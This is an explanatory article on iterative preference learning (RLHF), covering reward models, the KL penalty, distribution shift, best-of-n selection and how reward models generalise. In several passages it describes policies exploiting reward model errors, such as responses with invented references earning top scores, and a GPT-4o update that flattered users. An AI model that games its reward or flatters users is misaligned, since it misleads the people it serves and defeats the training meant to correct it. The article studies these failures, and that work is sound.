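# Iterative preference learning on a policy's own trajectories, and why reward model generalisation can hurt it

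## The loop of sampling, labelling and retraining

Iterative preference learning trains an AI system, called the policy, on a task that people can judge but nobody can write down as a formula. The policy produces trajectories, which are complete pieces of output such as a robot's sequence of states and movements or a chatbot's response to a prompt. People, or programs that stand in for them, compare two trajectories at a time and pick the better one, and each pick is a preference label. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher score, needs far more judgements than people can give. A second network, the reward model, therefore learns from the labels to score any trajectory, and the policy trains on those scores. The retrained policy behaves differently, people label some of its new trajectories, and the next round begins. For language models, this is usually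 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### A backflip and a chatbot

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula over joint angles and speeds. The policy started from random movement. A person watched two clips from the robot's trajectories, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare them. The reward model learned from all the comparisons so far, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated the policy to increase the predicted reward. The next clips came from the updated policy. The earliest clips presumably showed the robot falling over in different ways, and nobody could compare a poor flip with a good one until the policy had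 begun to produce flips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could repeatedly flip and land upright.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the same loop with language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers asked a model for help with text tasks such as answering questions or editing documents. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful of each pair. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train a policy. Roughly once a week they gave the crowdworkers newly trained policies to talk to, so the next comparisons were between better responses.

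### The reward model and the policy's objective

The standard bridge from labels to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives trajectory a the score r(a) and trajectory b the score r(b), the probability that a labeller prefers a is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, a has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. For a robot clip, r(a) is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step, while for a chatbot it is a single number at the end of the response.

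Fitting the reward model means finding parameters that make the observed labels probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss,

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs and a is the trajectory that the labeller preferred. If the reward model already puts a two points ahead, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss and further training changes little. If it puts b two points ahead, the pair adds 2.13, and training pushes r(a) up and r(b) down. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error. They assumed that labellers answer at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however lopsided the pair.

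This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every trajectory's score would leave it unchanged. It does not include trajectories outside the labelled pairs. The same parameters produce their scores, however, so fitting the labelled pairs changes those scores too, and the loss does not penalise a change in the wrong direction.

The policy's objective is a high score without too large a departure from a reference policy, often the policy as it stood before this training:

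J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π writes, and E is the average over both. The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy would rarely write. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model learned from responses similar to the reference policy's, and its scores are less reliable for responses that differ more from those.

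The penalty for divergence can be tiny in practice. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 per unit of divergence, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 in reward moves a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. They suspected they could have dropped the penalty altogether. A loop like theirs has to rely mostly on fresh labels to correct the reward model's errors.

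### The algorithm for several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the full loop as an algorithm. It starts with a policy, usually a language model already trained on example responses. Round k then goes as follows.

1. The policy from round k − 1 produces two trajectories for each prompt.
2. A labeller picks the better of each pair.
3. The new labels join those from earlier rounds, or replace them. Labels can carry over at this step.
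4. The reward model learns from the resulting set. It can carry over too, if the team averages it with earlier reward models or continues from the last one's parameters.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, with the KL penalty. It can carry over if training resumes from the last round's policy and does not return to the starting one.

Teams differ in what they keep between rounds, and the choice affects how well later rounds go. Bai and colleagues mixed old labels with new ones but trained new reward models and new policies each time. Christiano and colleagues kept training the same networks as new labels came in. Some methods train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Even if a team keeps nothing else, the last policy produced the trajectories in the new labels, so a behaviour that this policy never shows gets no label in that round.

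*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, distinguishes three schedules with rounds of different lengths. In offline RLHF, all the labels compare responses from the starting policy, so there is in effect one round. In periodic RLHF, the team retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points at intervals, every 25,600 labels in the experiments, using all the labels so far. In online RLHF, the reward model and the policy each take a small step after every 64 labels. The reference policy also moves, because it is a running average of recent policies, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually go.

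### Where the method came from

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) presented an early version of the loop for swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what it should do. The robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, and a program used the rankings to estimate how good any policy was. A search guided by that estimate then produced the next policy to demonstrate. The estimate was a weighted sum of the time the robot spent in each kind of situation, as recorded by its sensors and motors. Situations that no earlier policy had met had a weight of zero, so reaching them did not raise the estimate. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for policies unlike the earlier ones. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) selected demonstrations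 by how much ranking them was likely to help. A couple of dozen rankings then produced competent policies on two small test problems, driving a car up a mountain and treating cancer.

Christiano and colleagues applied the loop to deep neural networks and tested it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People labelled less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 labels nearly matched those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, the known formula that the labels replaced. The games were harder, and on Qbert the policy trained with human labels never got past the first level. Performance was also poor when all the labels were collected at the start of training. In Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the two sides repeated the same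 rally endlessly. They concluded that labelling has to continue throughout training.

Bai and colleagues had a related reason for repeating rounds with language models. They found their reward model least reliable at high scores and suspected that it had been trained on too few responses of that quality. A policy trained to score highly would produce more of them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* is the usual citation for this practice, though *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also credits 2020 work on summarisation. Outside text, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds with an agent that built towers on human instruction. The first round began with 55,000 recorded episodes, and the second added new labels to those from the first.

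### Who or what supplies the labels

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human labels for short clips took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which is under a cent each. Comparing two long responses takes more time and sometimes requires expertise. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for one from an AI judge, meaning a language model instructed to compare two responses. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 2026 prices of roughly $1 to more than $10 for a human label and less than one cent for an AI label. By these figures, a human label went from costing about 11 times as much as an AI label to at least 100 times as much. Users of a deployed product provide signals at no extra cost when they click thumbs-up or continue a conversation. With a simulated labeller, which is a program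 with a known reward function or a larger "gold" reward model, the only expense is computation.

Human labels are noisy. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, two raters agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time, according to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels, which come from a program or an AI model, have low noise and high bias. This matters in a loop because random errors tend to average out as labels accumulate, but a consistent bias does not. Despite the noise, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels on the robot tasks ranged from half as efficient as error-free synthetic labels to equally efficient. On one task the human labels did better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that was standing upright.

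User signals can be both noisy and biased. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

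A loop also depends on whether the labeller applies the same standard in every round. A simulated labeller does, unless the experimenters change it. Wolf and colleagues used one fixed seven-billion-parameter model throughout, so a fall in the scores it gives cannot come from a change of standard. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the labeller and drew each choice at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which adds realistic noise. This also guarantees that the formula inside the reward model they train is correct, which it may not be with real people. An AI judge's standard stays fixed only while the team keeps the same model and instructions, and if the policy serves as its own judge, the standard changes every round. Human standards change too. Nie and colleagues revised their annotators' questions during the project as new features and failures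 appeared, though they kept two core questions throughout. When old and new labels disagree in a loop like that, the reward model may be wrong, or the question may have changed.

### How often the rounds run now

Many teams still run a single round. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most implementations as offline, and *RLHF Deciphered* calls repeated rounds effective but expensive and slow. But *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the large deployed systems that have used repeated rounds.

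In the Meta project, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of their model from January 2024 onwards and released the last eight publicly between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks. For each version, they collected new conversations and annotations, trained new reward models and retrained the policy. The preference pairs were only partly on-policy (sampled from the current policy), because some of the alternative responses came from a pool of other models or from prompting a model to rewrite a response.

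*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a much faster loop at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The loop can ship a new version of the company's coding model every five hours. Daily Dose of DS dates the post to March 2026. Cursor also reports that releasing a version of its code-completion model and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. These loops resemble preference learning but are not quite examples of it, because the reward comes from what users do after a response, not from comparing two trajectories. They show that the delay between a policy's behaviour and its next retraining can shrink from weeks to hours once people stop labelling by hand.

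Even with more frequent rounds, the reward model has to score responses that people have not labelled. In one stage of their work, Bai and colleagues trained policies on 506,000 prompts, of which a language model had written 369,000. Crowdworkers had not compared any responses to those 369,000 prompts, and the policy also wrote new responses to the other 137,000 that nobody had seen. The reward model scored all of these responses by generalisation, which is the effect that labels have on the scores of unlabelled trajectories. Those scores shaped the policy that produced the next batch for labelling, so generalisation can make later rounds better or worse.

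## How the policy changes the data its reward model must judge

In each round, the reward model learns from labels on the last policy's trajectories, then scores new trajectories as the policy trains. Distribution shift is the difference between the trajectories the reward model learned from and those it has to score. It usually grows during a round, because training is meant to change the policy's behaviour. Training the reward model on labels for the new policy's trajectories removes the shift, but it returns as the policy trains further.

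The size of the shift at the start of a round depends on which policy the team trains from and which labels it keeps. If training resumes from the last policy, the first trajectories resemble those labelled most recently, which is why Wolf and colleagues expect fresh labels to make the reward model harder to exploit. If training returns to the starting policy, the first trajectories resemble those labelled earliest, so a team that kept only the newest labels would face a shift from the first step.

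*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally contrasts online preference learning with a single round of labelling. In a single round, all the labels compare responses from the starting policy, so the reward model has no influence on its data. In the online version, the policy used to gather label t depends on the first t − 1 labels, so an early error in the reward model affects which responses people compare later.

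The policy can also change the situations in which it acts. A robot that has learned to stand reaches positions that a fallen robot never reaches. In a long conversation, a chatbot's earlier replies become part of the prompt for its later ones. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the policies trained over repeated rounds. The reward model's predictions were based on conversations in which other models had written the earlier turns, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies under test. This difference accounted for a significant part of the overestimate.

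More labels on the old policy's responses may not make the reward model accurate on the new policy's. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider a reward model trained with unlimited labels on the old policy's responses. They assume that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. The parameters that best fit preferences over the old policy's responses are then generally not the best for the new policy's.

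In a toy example, a policy picks points in a square. The true reward is shaped like a bumpy surface, and the reward model has only four hidden units. The policy starts near the centre, where the reward model ranks pairs of points well. As the policy moves away, the reward model's accuracy falls quickly, and the true reward rises at first and then declines.

### How much the average error can grow

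A short calculation limits the damage. Let e(x, y) be the size of the reward model's error on response y to prompt x, which is never negative. For a given prompt, the average error under the new policy is

E_new[e] = Σ π_new(y|x) · e(x, y)

= Σ π_old(y|x) · [π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] · e(x, y)

≤ M · E_old[e],

where the sums run over all responses and M is the largest value of the ratio in square brackets. The second line multiplies and divides by the old policy's probability, a step known as a change of measure. The third line replaces every ratio with the largest one. If no response has become more than five times as likely, the average error is at most five times what it was. Ackermann and colleagues use the ratio in the second line for another purpose, to reweight old labels towards the current policy.

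The bound is useful only if M is small. Language models give every possible response some probability, so M is finite, but a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear among 50,000 labelled pairs. Probability ratios also multiply across the words of a text, so if training makes each of 100 successive words 1.2 times as likely, the whole passage becomes about 83 million times as likely.

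The guarantee weakens quickly as the KL divergence grows, because the divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, so M must be at least e raised to the power of the divergence. A divergence of 20, well within the range that Bai and colleagues saw in training, implies that some response has become at least 485 million times as likely. The bound then allows almost any error, although the actual error may still be small.

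Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use an average in place of the largest ratio. Let C be the average of π_new/π_old over the new policy's responses. Then

E_new[e] ≤ √(C · E_old[e²]).

A response with a very large ratio now matters little if the new policy still rarely produces it. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general. For any method of choosing a response using the reward model's scores, there are cases where the true reward is lower than a good policy's by at least a quarter of that square root.

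These results describe the worst case, in which the reward model is wrong about the responses the new policy produces. Generalisation can make the reward model more accurate than this. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a response, the labelled responses need only enough variety to determine d weights, however many responses are possible. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) defines coverage in this way and shows that a well-chosen reference policy can keep the square of its coverage measure to roughly d. But if the available trajectories never vary in the relevant way, the labels cannot determine a weight, and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) notes that no strategy for choosing what to label can recover the missing information.

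### Selecting the best of n responses

Best-of-n selection is a simple example of the bound. We sample n responses to a prompt from the old policy and keep the one the reward model scores highest. A response can be selected only if it appears among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability in a single sample. The largest ratio of new to old probability is therefore at most n.

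Suppose 1% of the old policy's responses contain invented references, and the reward model gives these responses its top score. Selection returns one of them whenever the n draws include at least one, so the probability of selecting a response with invented references is 1 − 0.99^n. The table compares this probability with its upper bound, n × 1%. The last column gives the most KL divergence that selection can add, log n − (n − 1)/n, from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

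| n | Chance of returning a flawed response | Limit from the bound | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 4% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 15% | 16% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 47% | 64% | 3.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 100% | 4.5 |

At n = 16, the setting Bai and colleagues mostly used to collect data this way, the result almost reaches the limit. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses are flawed, although the KL divergence is only about 3. A KL penalty that allows divergences in the tens would not prevent this.

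Selection also helps, because drawing more responses makes it more likely that at least one is good. Huang and colleagues show that the loss from best-of-n has one term that shrinks roughly as C/n and another that can grow as √(n · E_old[e²]). The second term can grow because more draws reach rarer responses, which the reward model may badly misjudge. In one of their tests, on mathematical word problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. They also designed a selection rule that caps the ratio at a level independent of n, so that extra draws cannot push performance below a fixed guarantee.

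### Why accuracy on held-out labels is not enough

Teams commonly test a reward model on held-out labelled pairs. In the example above, only about 2% of pairs from the old policy contain exactly one response with invented references. A reward model that gets all of those pairs wrong and every other pair right is 98% accurate, but best-of-64 selection with it returns a response with invented references 47% of the time. A larger test set from the old policy would only make the 98% estimate more precise.

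In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri and colleagues argue that low training error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Ackermann and colleagues cite the paper among earlier works that connect distribution shift with overoptimisation, in which further training on a learned reward lowers the true reward.

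*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models on a fixed set of questions and then used them to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policies performed significantly worse when they and the reward model came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the policy. Within that range, a good match between reward model and policy seems to have mattered more than a higher score.

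Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on responses written by language models, then tested them on comparisons that included human-written text. One prompt asked how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The worse response was fluent but gave wrong figures for the Electoral College. The reward models scored the worse response much higher, even though the largest model was 86% accurate on the full set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues thought the unfamiliar source of the text might explain the mistake. A policy in training also produces text unlike the labelled responses, and it learns from the scores the reward model gives that text.

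### The evidence for fresh labels

Collecting labels on the new policy's trajectories brings the ratio back down. Suppose each round trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-16 responses. After four rounds, some responses could be 16^4, or 65,536, times as likely as they were under the starting policy, but at most 16 times as likely as they were one round earlier. The first ratio applies to a reward model trained only on labels from the starting policy, and the second applies to one that also has labels from the previous round's policy.

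Fresh labels also contain more examples of a flaw that is spreading. With the original reward model, the share of responses with invented references would rise from 1% to 15% after one round and to 92% after two. If people label 1,000 pairs of responses from the policy whose share is 15%, about 250 pairs will contain exactly one flawed response, compared with 20 in the first round. Each of these pairs gives the reward model a chance to learn that invented references are bad.

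Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the labels at the start of training. These results were averages over several runs, with 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for most Atari games. The labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so human error cannot explain the results. They blamed the changing mix of situations that the policy reached, which meant that the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. This may be why their Pong policy sometimes failed to score. An untrained player presumably loses many points and scores few, so the early clips would have shown little of what scoring looks like. Their usual method collected labels fastest at the start and halved the rate each time the length of training doubled. This gave the policy a reasonable reward model early on and left some labels for behaviour that appeared later.

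Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: the data contained few excellent responses, sophisticated responses may be harder to judge, and two excellent responses tend to have similar scores. New labels directly address only the first. Even after training on all the data, their reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the initial model, 70% on pairs chosen by best-of-n selection and 67% on pairs from the repeated rounds. The last group was also the smallest, with 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, so the drop does not show how much of the difficulty would remain with more labels.

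Bai and colleagues also trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One used only comparisons from the initial model, while the other used an even split between the initial model, best-of-n selection and the repeated rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This result supports using newer data rather than more old data, but only a third of the mixture came from the repeated rounds, and the team thought that the quality of its crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

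The most detailed recent comparison of offline, periodic and online training comes from Asghari and colleagues, who trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with up to 200,000 simulated labels. They measured how often the simulated labeller preferred the trained model's responses to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. Periodic and online training both did much better than offline training with the same number of labels. Periodic training differs from offline training mainly in its use of fresh labels, so it tests their effect more cleanly than online training does, although the team tuned each method separately.

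Their best method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of offline learning with 200,000. This tenfold saving reflects more than fresh labels, because the method also generates 16 responses to each prompt and requests a label for the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model disagree most. Their estimate of a thousandfold saving at one million labels is an extrapolation.

A reward model trained on a fixed dataset of other models' responses also faces a shift between its training data and the policy's responses before the policy's training begins. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared responses to 2,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, with new responses from several starting policies. Overall, every policy gave higher probabilities to its own responses than to those in the collection.

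### Labels describe the last policy

Even the most recent labels compare trajectories from an earlier policy. The final policy's trajectories have no labels unless the team collects some to test it. New labels can correct the reward model's error about a behaviour only after that behaviour has become common enough to appear in the labelled trajectories.

A rare flaw can therefore survive several rounds. Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's responses has a certain flaw, and the reward model gives responses with that flaw its top score. Each round labels 1,000 pairs and then trains the policy to imitate best-of-16 selection. Labellers have about a 0.2% chance of seeing the flaw in round 1, 3% in round 2 and 40% in round 3. In round 4 they would see about eight examples on average. If eight are too few to lower the score, the next policy produces the flaw in 6% of its responses.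 Even if every label was correct, the labels from the first two rounds would probably not reveal the problem.

Shorter rounds reduce the shift between one batch of labels and the next but do not guarantee steady improvement. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms collapsed after enough training, even with a constant supply of fresh labels. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to the signal that strengthens or weakens each response. This change required no extra labels, which suggests that outdated labels were not the only cause.

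The policy also limits what people can compare. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* describes standard sampling as passive because it relies on the policy's own randomness for variety. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, concludes that when the policy rarely produces good behaviour, labelling its current responses cannot by itself overcome the lack of exploration. The reward model's scores for trajectories that no policy has yet produced depend entirely on how it generalises from the labels it has.

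## What it means for a reward model to generalise, and why the loop needs it

We can work out in which direction, and roughly how much, a label changes the scores of unlabelled trajectories by considering a single training step on the Bradley–Terry loss.

### How one label changes an unlabelled score

Suppose a labeller prefers trajectory a to trajectory b, and the reward model had given that choice a probability of p = σ(r(a) − r(b)). The loss on the pair is −log p. Its gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each of the reward model's parameters, is

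∇(−log p) = −(1 − p) · [∇r(a) − ∇r(b)].

Gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets how far:

change in parameters = η(1 − p) · [∇r(a) − ∇r(b)].

Now take a trajectory c that nobody has labelled. For a small step, the change in its score is roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters, so

Δr(c) ≈ η(1 − p) · [K(c, a) − K(c, b)], where K(c, a) = ∇r(c) · ∇r(a).

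We compute K(c, a) by multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. K is large if the two scores depend on the same parameters in the same way, and zero if they have no parameters in common. We can therefore use K to measure how similar two trajectories are under the reward model.

Suppose a is a short, correct answer, b is a long, repetitive answer, and c is a long answer with a useful worked example. Let η = 1, p = 0.5, K(c, a) = 0.1 and K(c, b) = 0.8. Then c loses 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 points. (Real learning rates are far smaller, and the change builds up over many steps.) If c resembles b mainly because both are long, its score falls even though the labeller might have liked it. If c were also repetitive, the same loss would be a correction.

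A label has little effect if the reward model already gave it a high probability. With p = 0.95, c's score would fall by only 0.035. Whatever a and b have in common cancels out, so c's score doesn't change if c resembles both equally, perhaps because all three answer the same question.

A small enough step always moves the labelled pair in the right direction, because the lead r(a) − r(b) grows by η(1 − p) times the squared length of ∇r(a) − ∇r(b), which is never negative. The formula gives no similar guarantee for c.

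*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) derives the formula for a reward model in which only the final layer is trained and the underlying language model's internal representations of text stay fixed. The score is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, K is the inner product of two representations, and the formula is exact. In this case, the language model's original training determines which responses count as similar before anyone labels a pair.

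When all the layers train, the formula is only approximate, and K changes with the parameters, though it stays nearly fixed in very wide networks. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others was roughly stable during language model fine-tuning. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites evidence that predictions computed from K alone perform about as well as actual fine-tuning on some vision and language tasks. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that several earlier studies assumed, without measuring, that fine-tuning stays close to this approximation. The formula is a good guide to which scores a label will move and in which direction, but a weaker guide to their values after thousands of steps.

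### What a lookup table would miss

A lookup table is a reward model with a separate adjustable number for every trajectory, so K is 1 between a trajectory and itself and 0 otherwise. With the same η and p as before, the label raises a by 0.5, lowers b by 0.5 and changes nothing else, so a wrong label does no damage outside its own pair.

A comparison also changes no scores in the table outside that pair. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write about 10^94 different 20-token responses. If people compare 44,000 pairs, the table has scores for at most 88,000 responses, and nearly everything the policy writes next would still have the table's starting score. The policy can't learn from responses that all earn the same reward. A robot whose joints can take any angle has the same problem, because it would almost never repeat a labelled clip exactly.

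Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to backflip with 900 comparisons because each comparison also changed the reward model's scores for clips that nobody had watched. The loop therefore needs generalisation, and the useful question is which of those scores a comparison should change.

### Training on unlabelled prompts and responses

We can see what generalisation adds by comparing the usual loop with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains only on labelled responses. DPO fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces r(x, y) with the implicit reward β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is high for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy.

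Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, separate the errors that hold a policy back. The reward model may be wrong by up to ε_r on some response. The training prompts are a finite sample, which adds an error ε_s, and if the policy trains only on the two labelled responses to each prompt, that adds ε_a. Without a KL penalty, they show that

true reward lost ≤ 2ε_r + 2ε_s + 2ε_a when training only on labelled responses,

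true reward lost ≤ 2ε_r + 2ε_s when the policy trains on its own responses.

New prompts without labels also reduce ε_s. Neither kind of extra data reduces ε_r, so the gain depends on the reward model generalising correctly. Because these are upper bounds, a smaller one does not prove that a method does better in any given case.

They tested the idea on small artificial problems. In one, a prompt was a number between 0 and 1, there were four possible responses, and the true reward was a weighted sum of two features. The reward model learned from 20 labels and got between 60% and 80% of its own training pairs right. Policies trained on the reward model's scores came closer to the best possible policy than DPO did, even when they used the same features as the reward model. When they used different features, 200 extra unlabelled prompts improved them further. DPO did well near the labelled prompts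 and worse elsewhere.

The other problem used neural networks, prompts made of 50 numbers, ten possible responses and 50 labels. Training on the reward model's scores again clearly beat DPO. Using twice as many unlabelled prompts as labelled ones improved results further, but adding more helped little.

In both problems, the labelled responses came from a policy that chose uniformly at random, so each possible response appeared about ten times in the labels. No later policy could produce a kind of response that was missing from them. The experiments show that a reward model can generalise usefully from a few labels to new prompts, but they do not test the harder case in which training leads the policy to new kinds of response.

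### Why fitting a reward model first can help

It is odd that a reward model helps at all, since it learns only from the labels, which DPO also has. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and training through a reward model end at the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the best solution each time.

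Their experiments gave a different result. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the reward model and the policy from the same network and using the same labels for both. For the two-stage route, they sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy on the best and worst with the DPO loss. Both routes used the same loss and settings, so only the training pairs differed. The table gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human-written one, using figures from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

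| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the labels | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on the labels, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Reward model's pairs, from the starting policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward model's pairs, after DPO on the labels | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training the starting policy on the reward model's pairs, with no new human labels, beat DPO on the existing human labels by about six points at both sizes. Training the DPO policy further on such pairs added 9.6 points at the smaller size and 4.5 at the larger. The result for two passes of DPO shows that extra training steps explain only part of the gain in the last row.

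Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed their result, which suggests that the extra pairs did not help merely by making training easier. Li and colleagues did gain from new prompts, perhaps because they had labels for so few. The gain Swamy and colleagues found also remained when all the labelled summaries came from the starting policy, which suggests that it did not depend on a reward model benefiting more than a policy from varied data.

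They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the labels are enough to find a decent reward model but too few to determine a good policy directly. Training the policy on the reward model then limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

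The theory also predicts that the gain should vanish when judging a summary is as hard as writing it. For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, the reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary that the models were not given, and the reward model did not improve the score (0.354 without it, 0.352 with it). This second test is weaker evidence because a reward that depends on hidden text is hard for any reward model to learn, so the gain could vanish even if reward models usually help for some other reason.

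Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. A model that used the implicit reward picked the true cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but it never produced a correct cycle. A policy can therefore learn to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them. Razin and colleagues allow that the difference in difficulty between checking and finding may still affect the quality of the trained policies, which the summarisation experiments measured.

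### Spread, capacity and accuracy

People use "generalises well" for at least three properties of a reward model. Spread is how much a label changes the scores of other trajectories, and K describes it. Capacity is the range of scoring functions the parameters can represent. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs the model ranks correctly.

A lookup table has unlimited capacity and no spread, so its accuracy on pairs of new trajectories is 50%, the same as guessing. A reward model with one parameter w, which scores a response as w times its length, has almost no capacity. But its K(c, a) is the length of c times the length of a, so a single label changes every score. If labellers prefer the longer response 65% of the time, this model's accuracy is 65%. A larger network can represent more functions, but that alone does not stop a label on one response from changing the score of another.

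Razin and colleagues show that otherwise similar reward models can generalise very differently. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds started from the same language models, and both learned to rank every pair of the original responses correctly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' rankings of the paraphrases the wrong way. Razin and colleagues explain that when training makes one word more likely in an implicit reward model, it takes probability away from other words that could have stood in the same place, including synonyms.

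On real preference data the differences were smaller, and neither type was more accurate on every test. After training on UltraFeedback, the ordinary reward models were 75% accurate on held-out pairs and the implicit ones 65%. On paraphrased and translated responses the figures were 67% and 60%. On mathematics and code, the implicit models were more accurate, at 72% against 62% for the ordinary ones.

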